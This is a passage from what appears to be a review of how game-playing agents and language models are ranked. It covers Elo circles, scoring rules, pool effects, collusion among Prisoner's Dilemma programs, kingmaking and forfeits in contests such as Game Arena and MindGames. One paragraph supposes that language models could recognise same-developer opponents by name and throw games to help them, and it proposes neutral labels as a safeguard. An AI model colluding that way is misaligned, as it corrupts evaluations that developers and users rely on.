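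In the example, a 55% win rate corresponds to a rating gap of 35 points and a 95% win rate to about 512. If only A–B and A–C are played, A finishes 35 points above both opponents. If only A–C and B–C are played, A finishes 35 points above C and B finishes 512 above C, so B is 477 points above A. Real schedules are less extreme, but any scheduler that cuts lopsided matchups pushes the ratings toward the first result.

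Whether Elo's order is wrong depends on what the ranking is used for. B wins more games against this pool, so someone choosing an agent to face similar opponents might prefer B. But the order is misleading for anyone who wants to know which of the two would win a match between them.

### A circle among trained teams

Real circles occur among programs. Besides the Go programs described earlier, there is a clear case in simulated soccer. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained two-player teams by reinforcement learning and ran a million matches among ten teams produced by different training methods. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A.

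These percentages alone don't prove a circle, because a drawn match counts for both teams. But Nash averaging gave weight to these three teams and to none of the other seven, which happens only if the three beat one another in a circle or tie exactly. Each pair played about 22,000 matches on average, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Different training methods can therefore produce teams with distinct weaknesses, at least in a game that no team played perfectly.

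### No circles in Werewolf

The largest published search for circles among language models used Game Arena's Werewolf tournament, in which eight models played 31,472 games. For each pair of models in a game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave a win to the one with the higher score, and then checked which model in each pair had more wins. The full data contained no circles. The models beat 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 opponents, a pattern that is only possible without circles.

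The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of 31,472 games from the data, with replacement, and found an average of 0.047 circles per sample. When they drew only 1,000 games at a time, the average rose to 2.048. Eight equal models would produce 14 circles of three on average, so even the smaller samples had relatively few. An evaluator who had stopped after 1,000 games could still have reported two circles that would have disappeared with more games. These circles most likely involved Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose Elo ratings were within 14 points of one another.

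Werewolf is a poor game for finding matchup circles, though, because one agent's advantage over another has little effect on who wins. Each game has two werewolves and six players on the village side, so there are twelve pairings between opposing players, and each team wins or loses together. If A is a werewolf and B a villager, only one pairing is A against B. Suppose A deceives B so well that it would win 70% of the time if only that pairing mattered. If all twelve pairings count equally and the rest are even, this advantage raises the werewolves' chance of winning from 50% to only about 52%. A's general skill as a werewolf matters far more because it affects six pairings.

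A circle could still appear among models with nearly equal overall skill. Each pair of models has more than 10,000 comparisons on average, enough to detect an effect of two percentage points. Between models further apart, the difference in general skill would outweigh such an effect. The absence of circles is therefore good evidence that the Werewolf ranking is consistent for mixed groups of eight, but weak evidence that no model is especially good at deceiving a particular other model.

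The results were less orderly when the researchers ranked pairs of teammates instead of single models. Maximal lotteries in rounds sorted the 28 possible pairs into only six tied groups. Close results or real circles probably explain more of this grouping than missing data, which the researchers suggest may be the cause. Of the 756 entries in the comparison table, 368 were empty, but 336 of those had to be empty because two pairs that share a model can't play against each other. Only 32 of the 420 possible entries were missing.

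### Upsets in poker

Two-player poker tests matchups directly. The table shows each model's average winnings in Game Arena's 900,000-hand tournament, in big blinds per 100 hands, and three of its betting habits before the first shared cards appear. In that round, the player "on the button" acts first and can raise to try to win the forced bets immediately. The opponent can fold, call or raise again.

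| Model | Winnings (95% interval) | Raises on the button | Folds to that raise | Raises again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47 (40 to 54) | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | 30 (22 to 38) | 87% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | 27 (15 to 39) | 95% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 (12 to 24) | 88% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 (6 to 20) | 89% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 (0 to 12) | 72% | 34% | 16% |
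| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 (−18 to −2) | 79% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 (−19 to −11) | 53% | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19 (−27 to −10) | 84% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 (−103 to −87) | 98% | 21% | 18% |

GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. If a match is one 100-hand session, each pair played 200 matches, and the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The 65% result is almost certainly not due to luck, though the 55% result could be.

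Playing styles may explain these results. GPT-5 mini raised on the button with nearly every hand, and Gemini 3 Pro folded to such raises more often than any other model, so GPT-5 mini may have won many small pots uncontested. Grok 4 reraised more than half the time when facing a raise, and it beat GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches.

An upset between two models is part of a circle only if a third model completes it. GPT-5 mini beat both Gemini models and lost to the other seven, so there is a circle if either Gemini beat one of those seven. For example, Grok 4 beat GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 mini beat Gemini 3 Pro, so the three form a circle if Gemini 3 Pro beat Grok 4. The third model can't be GPT-5.2, which beat everyone, or o3, which lost only to GPT-5.2, so it would have to be Grok 4, one of the two Claude models, DeepSeek V3.2 or Grok 4.1 Fast.

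The winnings table can't show whether any models beat one another in a circle, and the match results that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe in their text neither contain a complete circle nor rule one out. With no ties and no circles, the ten models would have beaten 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0 opponents. Grok 4 beat only three and GPT-5 mini two, so they would have to be seventh and eighth, with the two Geminis last. Grok 4 would then have lost to both Claude models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and Gemini 3 Flash would have lost to at least eight of its nine opponents despite making a profit. This is possible, because a player that folds often can lose many sessions narrowly and make up for it in a few large pots. Any other set of results without ties would contain a circle. Readers can check the published heat map of all 45 pairings, where one win by either Gemini over any of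 the five remaining models would be enough to show a circle.

Even without a circle, the ranking depends heavily on what counts as winning. Grok 4 is third by chips, although it had a losing or even record against six of its nine opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute this to large wins in favourable matchups. If GPT-5 mini's losses were split evenly among its opponents, Grok 4's share would be about 10.5 of the 27 big blinds it won per 100 hands. *Alpha-Kitten* similarly reports that in Exploding Kittens, one agent had the most total wins and another beat the most opponents. A later section covers the circles in that game.

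### Where a single order is safe

The evidence for a single ranking is strongest for broad tiers in chess, particularly among the best players. The main pattern in strong human players' results had no circles, and the spinning-top theory gives a reason to expect few of them at high skill. Language models may still beat one another in circles, because they play well below the best engines and many of them may sit in the wide part of the spinning top, where circles are more common.

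Results from other games are somewhat reassuring. In SocialGym, He and colleagues recalculated each model's rating using only its games against the top three models, then only the middle four, then only the bottom three. The ratings changed little, whereas a strong circle across these groups would have made some models' ratings much higher against one group than another. Smaller circles within a group, or within one of the 18 games, could still have gone undetected because their effects cancelled out.

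Rankings in the middle of a leaderboard are less reliable. On Game Arena's combined leaderboard of November 2026, eleven models from GPT-6.1 Terra to GPT-5.2 are within 34 rating points, so the predicted win rate between any two of them is at most 55%. Even if each model had a single true strength, some of them could easily beat one another in a circle by chance.

Poker and other games of hidden information need more caution at every level, because some opponent can exploit any predictable habit. Bertrand and colleagues, in tests on programs' results, improved most on Elo's predictions in games such as Blotto and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. A developer choosing a poker agent should therefore look at the individual matchups, even when one agent leads the table as clearly as GPT-5.2 did.

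Combining games can also create circles that no single game contains. Suppose three agents rank A, B, C in chess, B, C, A in poker, and C, A, B in bargaining. A then beats B in two of the three games, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Real models also differ in which games they play well. In Game Arena's first ten-game release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had combined ratings of 247 and 243. Plomecka and colleagues report that Opus 5 won their matchup in every board game except chess, while Sol won 118 of their 200 poker sessions.

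## How far a ranking changes with the pool, the game and the scoring rule

Even when no agents beat each other in a circle, their ranking may change with different opponents, another game or a different scoring rule. The three views also disagree about this. Defenders of a single rating expect the order to carry over to new opponents. Supporters of equilibrium and voting methods hope to correct for an unbalanced pool by choosing the weights well. Advocates of outside opponents doubt that results within a pool predict results beyond it.

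### Exploding Kittens

The most detailed evidence comes from *Alpha-Kitten*, which covers 1.33 million two-player games of Exploding Kittens. A player who draws the pile's one Exploding Kitten without holding a Defuse card loses. Players can skip a draw, pass their turns to the opponent or cancel the opponent's move, and neither sees the other's hand. Luck matters so much that small differences in skill show up only over hundreds of games.

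The agents came from ten training runs that followed five recipes. Under four of the recipes, an agent first learned to copy several "teachers", mostly earlier trained programs. Every agent practised for 1.25 million games against saved copies of itself and a set of fixed opponents. Recipe A-plus differed from recipe A only in making the agent face fixed opponents more often. Near the end of training, fixed opponents still accounted for almost 60% of A-plus's games, compared with about 30% under the two B recipes.

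The ten best saved versions from each recipe played in a 50-agent round robin, with 500 games per pair. The top 20 then played in a playoff, with 2,000 games per pair. Each of these 20 also played a random player, a simple rule-based bot and two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The table gives averages for each recipe. An agent's playoff place depends on how many opponents it beat.

| Recipe | Agents in playoff | Average place of 20 | Wins against language models | Wins against rule-based bot | Wins against random player |
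|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus (varied teachers, more fixed opponents) | 3 | 17.7 | 92.7% | 97.3% | 93.9% |
| B-grpo (teachers from one algorithm) | 9 | 5.4 | 88.4% | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| D (no teachers) | 2 | 10.0 | 87.6% | 94.8% | 90.2% |
| B-ppo (teachers from another algorithm) | 1 | 18.0 | 87.0% | 91.0% | 85.9% |
| A (varied teachers) | 5 | 14.0 | 85.2% | 95.4% | 89.7% |

A-plus did best against every outsider but almost worst in the playoff. Across all 20 agents, the correlation between playoff rank and rank against the language models was −0.12, so the playoff did not predict those results. With only 20 agents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Much of the mismatch comes from the three A-plus agents. Among the other 17, there is a weak correlation of about 0.33.

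Sampling noise explains only part of the low correlation. Each agent played 400 games against the language models, and noise accounts for roughly a third of the variation in those scores, which would weaken a strong correlation but not hide it. Selection probably matters more, because the 20 agents had already come through two rounds within the pool, which left few of the weak players who are most likely to lose to every opponent. The correlation would probably be higher across all skill levels.

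The mismatch is clearer against the rule-based bot, which each agent played 1,000 times. The figures give a rank correlation of about −0.5, so agents that finished higher in the playoff tended to do worse against the bot. The playoff champion beat all 19 rivals but came 18th of 20 against the bot, winning 92.6% of its games.

The champion did much better against the language models, winning 92.2% of those games. The best score was 92.8%, a difference that luck could explain. The champion would have been a good choice for an evaluator who needed one agent to play these two models, but the ranking of the agents below it would have been misleading. Equilibrium or voting weights would still have put the champion first, because it beat every other agent.

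The playoff may have been a poor guide because its field was narrow. Its 20 agents came from five training runs, and nine of the agents came from a single B-grpo run. A high place therefore depended heavily on doing well against the similar agents from that run, which is the same problem that clones cause in a round robin.

The results are weaker evidence for the A-plus recipe itself. Its agents had practiced against both the random player and the rule-based bot, so only the language models were new opponents. The A-plus agents' lead over the recipe A agents against the language models is too large to be luck in the games. But all three A-plus agents came from one training run and all five A agents from another, so repeating either run might give a different result.

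### Circles and upsets in the same pool

In the 50-agent round robin, about 171 of the 1,140 possible trios among the top 20 agents (15%) were circular, meaning that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Coin flips would produce 285 circular trios (25%), so the 15% share alone doesn't prove that any of them weren't due to chance. In the playoff, the same 20 agents played four times as many games per pair, and their win totals imply 105 circular trios (9%). Luck probably produced many of the circular trios in the round robin and may have produced some of those in the playoff.

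The upsets are better evidence that one rating per agent is not enough. In 26 of the 190 pairs among the top 20, the lower-rated agent won clearly, meaning the 95% interval for its win rate lay entirely above 50%. Luck would produce only about five such upsets even if all 190 pairs were evenly matched, because an evenly matched pair produces a clear winner one time in 20, and that winner is the lower-rated agent about half the time.

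Most of the 26 must therefore be real, but they need not belong to circles. Some may arise because an agent that wins narrowly is rated below one that beats weak opponents by large margins, as in the earlier example without a circle. At least one agent near the top of this pool fits that explanation, as its results under two scoring rules show below.

### Humans and language models in Colonel Blotto

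The playoff agents met outsiders only after the ranking was complete. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, instead changed the mix of entrants within the tournament. They ran three round robins of Colonel Blotto, presented as an election. Each entrant divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. The entrant with more trips to a state wins it, and the entrant with more states wins the match. An entry is a fixed list of nine numbers, so a rematch always gives the same result.

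The first tournament had 205 human entries. The second had 207 human entries and a small group from language models, and the third had 207 of each. Humans took all of the top ten places every time, so that result did not depend on the mix. It only describes the best of about 200 volunteers, though. On average, humans in the third tournament won 4.63 states per match and the models won 4.37. Entries closed in November 2025, and some of the models were very small, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

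The order among the human entries did change. The winner of the first two tournaments came fourth in the third. People could change their entries between tournaments, so a new winner might simply have had a new idea. Two entries that finished near the top of all three allow a fairer comparison:

| Trips to the nine states | Humans only | A few models | Half models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5, 13 | 166 points (1st) | 187 points (1st) | 350 points (4th) |
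| 2, 16, 1, 17, 23, 16, 2, 22, 1 | 156.5 points (3rd) | 172.5 points (3rd) | 351 points (2nd) |

These two lists draw when they play each other, with 4.5 states each, so which one ranks higher depends entirely on the other entrants. The first list led by 14.5 points when there were few models, and trailed by one point when models made up half the field.

The mix had a larger effect on how many states each type of entry won. Dagaev and colleagues counted the "strong" states in each entry, those with more than 11 trips. In the first tournament, human entries with eight strong states won an average of 4.36 states per match, and the average rose steadily as the number of strong states fell, reaching 4.76 for entries with four. In the third tournament, the order was exactly reversed, with averages falling from 5.62 states for entries with eight strong states to 4.54 for entries with four.

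The way the models allocated their trips is a likely reason for the reversal. An even split of 100 trips gives each state about 11, and many of the models' numbers were around 10 to 12. An entry with 12 trips in each of eight states beats an even split in almost every state. Only about three human entries had eight strong states, so their average is rough, but the same reversal appears in the more common types of entry.

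### The same models in different games

Changing the game can reorder the same models just as much. In Game Arena's tournaments of February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led both chess and Werewolf but came eighth of ten in poker, where it lost chips overall. GPT-5.2 won the poker tournament and came fourth in chess and third in Werewolf. Claude Opus 4.5 came eighth of eleven in chess but fourth in poker and Werewolf.

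The rank correlation between chess and poker is only 0.16 for the ten models that played both. For the eight models that played all three games, it is about 0.6 between chess and Werewolf and 0.2 between poker and Werewolf. Correlations from so few models are imprecise, but the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in poker is far too large to be due to luck. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that the models differ sharply in strength within each game, but that these differences are not consistent from game to game.

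Games that seem to test similar skills can also rank models differently. In SocialGym's bluffing games, the small model Gemma3-4B came third and the larger Gemma3-27B came last. He and colleagues found that bluffing, economic and simple matrix games each reordered the ten models by more than noise would explain. But hidden-role games and alliance games gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.88.

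The overall SocialGym ranking hides most of this. Hidden-role games make up 43% of its episodes, so the ranking partly reflects how many of these games the designers included. Weighting the five families of games equally barely changes the order, which has a correlation of 0.96 with the original. However, the overall ranking is still a poor guide for someone who mainly wants a model that can bluff or bargain. For example, GPT-5-mini ranked first overall but accepted 81% of the bargaining offers that gave it less than half.

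Even within one game, the ranking can depend on the role. In Resistance, hidden spies try to sabotage missions while the other players try to keep them off the teams. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of the ten models when playing against the spies (1296) but ranked near the middle as a spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B also ranked near the middle as a spy but had the lowest rating when playing against them (603). A single rating for Resistance would average the two roles, even though these models are much better at one than the other.

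*MINDGAMES* (2026) gives a milder example from a competition between purpose-built agents, which drew 944 agents from 76 teams. In2AI and RLGaming were among the top three teams in the division for small models. In2AI finished ahead of RLGaming by 7 rating points in Colonel Blotto and 20 in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, but RLGaming led by 1.6 in the word game Codenames. In2AI was clearly stronger over the three games, and its small deficit in Codenames may be noise.

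The format also matters. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 12 video games. Proprietary models were far ahead of open ones when each model played alone for a score, but the gap narrowed when models played against one another. The two gaps are measured in different units, so their sizes are hard to compare directly. Still, a developer who saw only the head-to-head results would probably have underestimated how far behind the open models were when playing alone.

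### Games won and opponents beaten

An evaluator also has to decide what to count. In the 50-agent Exploding Kittens round robin, the final version of recipe A won the most games but came only eighth by the number of opponents it beat:

| Agent | Share of games won | Opponents beaten (of 49) | Easiest opponent | Hardest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A, final version | 58.5% (1st) | 38 (8th) | 76% | 37% |
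| Later playoff champion | 57.0% (2nd) | 47 (1st) | 70% | 49% |

The agent from recipe A beat weak opponents by large margins but lost to 11 others. The champion beat almost everyone, usually by smaller margins. When all pairs play equally often, a Bradley-Terry rating ranks agents by their total wins, while the Copeland rule ranks them by how many opponents they beat. Switching between the two rules moved 23 of the 50 agents by two or more places.

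Which count to use depends on how the agent will be used. For a single game against an opponent drawn at random from this pool, the agent from recipe A is the better choice, with a 58.5% chance of winning. For a majority-wins series of several hundred games against one such opponent, the champion is better, because it is the favourite against 47 of the 49 opponents, while the agent from recipe A is the favourite against 38. The champion is also safer if the other side can choose which agent to send, since its worst matchup is nearly even.

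The effect of the scoring rule also depends on the pool. When only the top 20 played again, the agent from recipe A lost many of its easy opponents. Its share of games won fell to 53.9%, just behind the champion's 54.5%, though that difference could be luck. It beat 8 opponents and lost to 11, which dropped it to ninth by number of opponents beaten. Ranking by games won rewards an agent for beating the weakest entrants by wide margins, so the ranking can change when those entrants leave.

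The Blotto tournaments had the same split between margins and wins. Entries with eight strong states won the most states on average in the third tournament, but every entry in the top ten had exactly five, the smallest number that wins a nine-state match. An example with three entries shows how this happens:

| Entry | States won against the other two | Average | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: 12 trips in eight states, 4 in the ninth | 8 against Even, 4 against Focused | 6 | 1 |
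| Focused: 2, 16, 1, 17, 23, 16, 2, 22, 1 | 5 against Spread, 5 against Even | 5 | 2 |
| Even: 11 trips in every state | 1 against Spread, 4 against Focused | 2.5 | 0 |

Spread wins the most states because it beats Even by a wide margin, while Focused wins the most matches because it takes just enough states each time. Focused would be the better plan in a real election, where winning the match is what counts, but Spread would be better for a business that earns money from every state it wins.

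### When models enter and retire

Public leaderboards run for years while their pools keep changing, and a change in the pool can shift the whole scale even if no agent has changed. Game Arena set the weakest model in its February 2026 chess ratings, DeepSeek V3.2, at zero. If DeepSeek were removed and the other gaps stayed the same, Claude Haiku 4.5 would become the new zero and every remaining rating would fall by 122 points, taking Gemini 3 Pro from 1325 to 1203.

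Fixing the average rating has a similar flaw. If ten models average 1000 and an eleventh enters at 1330, the average rises to 1030, so the evaluator has to subtract 30 points from every model. If stronger models kept entering for several years, an unchanged model would seem to get steadily worse.

Plomecka and colleagues keep the rating scale steady by fixing the average rating of the models whose entries have not changed. Those models' individual ratings can still shift as they meet new opponents, so the ratings still depend on the pool.

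Retirement causes a harder problem, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list among the open questions for Game Arena. Once a company withdraws a model, that model can't play newer ones, so the evaluator has to compare them through a chain of models that played each other. This works if a single number can describe each agent's strength, but the errors accumulate along the chain. If each of four links has a standard error of 40 points and the errors are independent, the final comparison has a standard error of 80. If the result on one link depends on how the two agents' styles match up, playing more games on that link won't remove the resulting error.

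The simplest protection is to have each new model play as many existing models as possible. Game Arena's scheduler starts each new model with a full allowance of games against every model that can still play. A retired model's games can stay in the fit if the company behind it did not change the model while it was playing.

*MINDGAMES* offers a stricter solution, a frozen reference pool called MG-Ref. It consists of top-ranked agents from the competition's division for small open models, chosen partly because they made few illegal moves. The pool has agents from three teams for Colonel Blotto, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames, and from four teams for Secret Mafia, a social deduction game. A new agent plays each game 30 to 96 times. The reference agents and their ratings stay fixed, so two agents tested years apart face the same opponents and are rated on the same scale, and neither result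 depends on who else has entered since.

The drawback of fixed reference agents is that the pool is very small. A rating against three teams' agents may be a poor guide to play against anyone else, and developers can train against opponents that never change. The references will also become too weak to rank strong agents. An agent that truly wins 95% of its Colonel Blotto games against them has about a 21% chance of winning all 30, so a perfect score can't separate it from an agent that wins 99%. The evaluator would then need stronger references, and enough games between the old and new ones to put them on a common scale.

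## Wins that come from the tournament's rules, entries or errors

A program can finish high without playing the game well. Allied entrants may give it points, the rules may favour a routine it knows, or its opponents may lose by sending illegal moves. This is the third point on which the views on ranking differ. Defenders of a single rating rely on fair conditions to prevent such wins. Supporters of equilibrium and voting methods can discount copied entrants, and advocates of outside opponents would test the winner again elsewhere. No formula can find these wins from the win-rate matrix alone, because the matrix records a forfeit the same way as a win earned through good play.

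### Entrants that sacrifice themselves

In 2004, researchers reran Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Every program played every other, and the one with the most points won. Axelrod had allowed one program per researcher, but the new organisers invited people to enter several. Lewis (2004) announced in *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* that a group from the University of Southampton had won with programs that colluded.

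*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains how such a team works. Each program opens with a fixed sequence of moves that serves as a password. A helper that recognises the team's leader cooperates for the rest of the game while the leader defects, so the leader gets 5 points per round and the helper gets nothing. Helpers always defect against programs outside the team, which holds most rivals to about 1 point per round.

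Suppose 20 programs all cooperate with one another, and a leader that plays the same way enters with four helpers. Every program also plays a copy of itself, as in the real tournament. If we ignore the password moves, each of the 20 earns 60 points per round from the other 19 and its own copy, 3 from the leader and 4 from the helpers, for a total of 67. The leader earns 60 from the 20, 3 from its copy and 20 from the helpers, for a total of 83. Its 16-point lead comes entirely from the helpers, since it plays the 20 just as they play one another.

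The Southampton programs took the first three places in the main 2004 league. The best scored 117,057 points, and the best program from outside the team scored 100,611. Slany and Kienreich, who entered rival teams, report these figures in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They count 112 Southampton entries among 223 but are not sure that all of them colluded. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) puts the number at 60.

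A much smaller team can also win. Rogers and colleagues simulated tournaments with 18 rivals in which each move had a 10% chance of coming out wrong. The team's leader played tit-for-tat against outside programs, cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. The team won 48% of tournaments with one helper and 96% with four. With four helpers, the leader averaged 2.57 points per round, while an ordinary tit-for-tat program averaged 2.10.

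Errors make passwords harder to use. Two teammates with passwords of L moves recognise each other only if all 2L moves are error-free, which has probability 0.9^(2L). That is 53% for three moves and 23% for seven. A short password is more likely to survive errors, but strangers may play it by accident. Rogers and colleagues used an error-correcting code that spreads a five-move password over 15 moves and tolerates three errors. Teammates then recognised each other 89% of the time and mistook strangers for teammates about 6% of the time.

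The organisers had invited multiple entries, so the Southampton team broke no rule. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* quotes a critic who thought the approach violated the spirit of the game, in which the prisoners can't communicate. Either way, the leader's rank is weak evidence of how well it would do without its helpers.

### Why collusion is hard to stop

In response, the organisers ran a separate league in 2005 with one entry per team, which drew 50 programs. But an entrant can evade that limit by using other names. Slany and Kienreich had entered one of their 2004 teams under an invented name, Constantin Ionescu. That team's leader came fifth in the main league of 2005, and the organisers apparently never noticed.

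Detecting collusion is also unreliable. In the single-entry league, Slany and Kienreich noticed that some of the lowest-ranked programs kept cooperating with the winner while it defected. This looked like collusion, but those programs treated Slany and Kienreich's own entry the same way, and they swore it was not part of any team. The programs probably just had a weakness that a common pattern of moves triggered. Slany and Kienreich also give a proof that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding.

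Another remedy is an evolutionary tournament, in which programs that score well multiply and the others die out. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) argues that helpers then disappear quickly and the leader loses its advantage. This fits the example above, where each helper earns only 32 points per round. But Rogers and colleagues found that their team held up in such tournaments when errors could change a player's move. Their four helpers averaged 2.29 points per round, more than the best rival's 2.22, because teammates kept cooperating after errors that ended cooperation between strangers. Whether the remedy works therefore depends on how often such errors occur.

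A clone-proof rating would count identical helpers as one opponent, removing the advantage of entering many of them. Helpers that varied their moves could still count as separate opponents.

The same trick works in chess or poker if a weak entrant loses on purpose to a stronger one from the same developer. Language models may not need a password to recognize each other. In the sample poker hand that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print from Game Arena, the text the players see names both models. There is no sign that any model used this information, but replacing the names with neutral labels would be easy.

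### Kingmaking

In a game with three or more players, a player who can no longer win may still decide which of the others does. Game players call this kingmaking. It can't happen in a two-player game, because there is only one opponent to help.

In the MindGames contest's three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player chooses separately in each of five rounds whether to cooperate with each of the other two. The player with the highest total gets a reward of 1, and the other two get −1. Suppose that after four rounds A and B have 24 points each and C has 4. C can gain at most 10 points in the last round, so it can no longer win.

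A and B now defect against everyone. If C cooperates with A and defects against B, A finishes with 30 points and B with 26. If C does the reverse, B wins by the same score. In both cases C scores one point less than if it had defected against both, but its reward is −1 regardless.

If C chooses at random, kingmaking only adds noise, which more games will reduce. But if C always helps models from its own developer, or whichever player wrote the friendliest messages, more games will only make the evaluator more confident in a biased ranking. Hiding the players' identities helps reduce favoritism toward models from the same developer. Rewarding points or finishing places instead of only first place gives losing players a reason to keep playing for themselves.

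### Entering many versions and keeping the best

Hays and colleagues showed that a developer can also gain by submitting several entries, even if they never help one another, because each has another chance to be lucky. If 27 equally strong versions each have a rating with a standard error of 15 points, the highest rating will be about 30 points too high on average.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private model versions on the chatbot leaderboard LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Developers could withhold scores they disliked. When a developer enters copies openly, readers can at least see how many attempts it made.

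In the MindGames contest, the team In2AI may have won a close track because it had many versions of one model to choose from. It competed in the unlimited division, which allowed models of any size, and its versions took seven of the top ten places in that division's Colonel Blotto table. The highest-rated version had played only 31 games. In2AI won the division's three-game track with 38.0 points, which matches that version's average rating, and RLGaming came second with 37.1. The 0.9-point lead is smaller than its uncertainty, which is about 1.2 points when the published uncertainties are combined.

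In2AI was still a strong team. In the small-model division, where the tables list one entry per team, it won the same track by 7.4 points.

The best remedy for lucky selection is to choose a version first and then rate it only on new games. MindGames did part of this by freezing the entries and resetting all ratings before its final stage. But a team with several versions in the final could still benefit from the luckiest one.

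Developers can also tailor their entries to the leaderboard's prompts. Liu and colleagues simulated a series of new models, each of which had to rank first. Successive models specialised in whichever skills the prompts tested most when ranked by Elo, but stayed more balanced when ranked by equilibrium ratings. The simulation shows the incentive, but not how strongly real developers respond to it.

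### Rules that favour a routine

In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, the village side has a Seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player each night. Pilot games revealed a simple routine for the village, in which the Seer announces its role at once and the Doctor protects it every night. The werewolves then can't kill the Seer, who keeps revealing other players' roles.

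A model that knows a routine like this needs little skill at persuasion, which makes the game less useful as a test. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore tried four sets of rules. Gemini 3 Pro played all eight seats in 500 games under each set, and each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

| Rules | Village wins |
|---|---|
| Standard | 73.4% |
| The Doctor can't protect itself | 72.4% |
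| As above, but tied votes remove nobody and players speak and vote in a fixed order | 60.6% |
| As above, but the order rotates and the Doctor can't protect the same player two nights running | 56.7% |

The researchers adopted the last set. Their results raise some doubt about how much of the village's advantage came from the routine. The village's win rate fell most, by almost 12 points, while the Doctor could still protect the Seer every night. Banning this and rotating the order lowered the win rate by only another 4 points, which could be due to chance. The change to tied votes may have mattered more, since werewolves can save a partner by splitting the vote.

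A more even split between the two sides is also not proof that the game measures skill. A coin flip is perfectly balanced.

Gemini 3 Pro later finished first in the Werewolf tournament. Google makes the model and helped run the contest. Tuning the rules on the model's play could have given it an advantage. The researchers aimed for balance between villagers and werewolves, which doesn't directly help Gemini against other models, but the rules they chose may suit its habits. For example, a routine that fails against Gemini's werewolves might still work against another model's.

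Some evidence counts against deliberate favouritism. The code and game records are public, so outsiders can examine them. Gemini 3 Pro came eighth of ten in poker, which the same group organised, and it led in chess, where nobody adjusted the rules to its play. The poker result is weak evidence about Werewolf, though, because a bias in one game need not appear in another. The open code is more useful, because an outsider could balance the rules using a different model, or replay part of the tournament under standard rules, and see whether the order changes. Until someone does, it seems most likely that Gemini 3 Pro was good at this version of the game, with some doubt about whether it would lead in others.

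### The MindGames contest

Errors can affect a ranking even more than the rules do. The best evidence is *MINDGAMES*, the organisers' account of a 2025 contest in which 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games. Of these, 25,307 were on an open ladder that ran from July to October, and 4,264 were in the final in October and November.

The games were Colonel Blotto, the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Codenames and Secret Mafia. Codenames has two teams of two. One member of each team gives one-word clues, and the other guesses which words on the board the clues refer to. Secret Mafia has two mafia members, a doctor, a detective and two villagers. The organisers rated agents with TrueSkill, which tracks an agent's estimated skill and the uncertainty in that estimate.

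At first, teams raised their ladder ratings by repeatedly beating simple agents, which the organisers kept online so that entrants always had someone to play. Elo ratings can be inflated the same way. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win 91% of games. If it wins 99%, then with K = 32 it initially gains about 2.6 points per game on average, and it keeps gaining until the gap reaches about 800 points. Its rating rises even though its play against everyone else hasn't improved. In the final, the organisers matched entrants mostly with one another and required a minimum number of games.

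A larger problem was that many agents made invalid moves. The table shows the share of games with at least one error.

| Game | Ladder | Final | What happens after an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Mafia | 77.9% | 50.3% | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player; the game corrects invalid doctor and detective moves |
| Codenames | 85.4% | 38.6% | An illegal clue loses the game at once |
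| Colonel Blotto | 16.5% | 8.5% | Two invalid moves in a row lose the game |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 0% | The move becomes "cooperate" |

The zeros for the Prisoner's Dilemma don't mean that every agent followed the instructions. An agent that sends gibberish counts as cooperating with everyone, so any player that defects against it gets 5 points. Its errors can therefore determine which other player wins the tournament.

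### Wins by forfeit in Blotto and Codenames

An agent's win rate can be misleading when its opponents make invalid moves. In the small-model division of the Colonel Blotto final, Corleone won 40% of its 183 games, or about 73, not far behind the 48% of third-placed RLGaming. But 71 of those wins came because the opponent sent invalid moves. Corleone won only about two of the 112 games in which both sides made valid moves.

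Nearly all these forfeits came from Odyssean's agent, which forfeited 77 of its 79 games. The published counts imply that 71 of those forfeits were against Corleone. Beating a very weak opponent earns little in TrueSkill, so the forfeits distorted its ratings less than they distorted the win rate. Corleone's TrueSkill rating was 17.4 points and RLGaming's was 29.8.

In Codenames, the agents' own errors mattered more. Dividing each agent's wins by the games in which it gave no illegal clue changes the picture:

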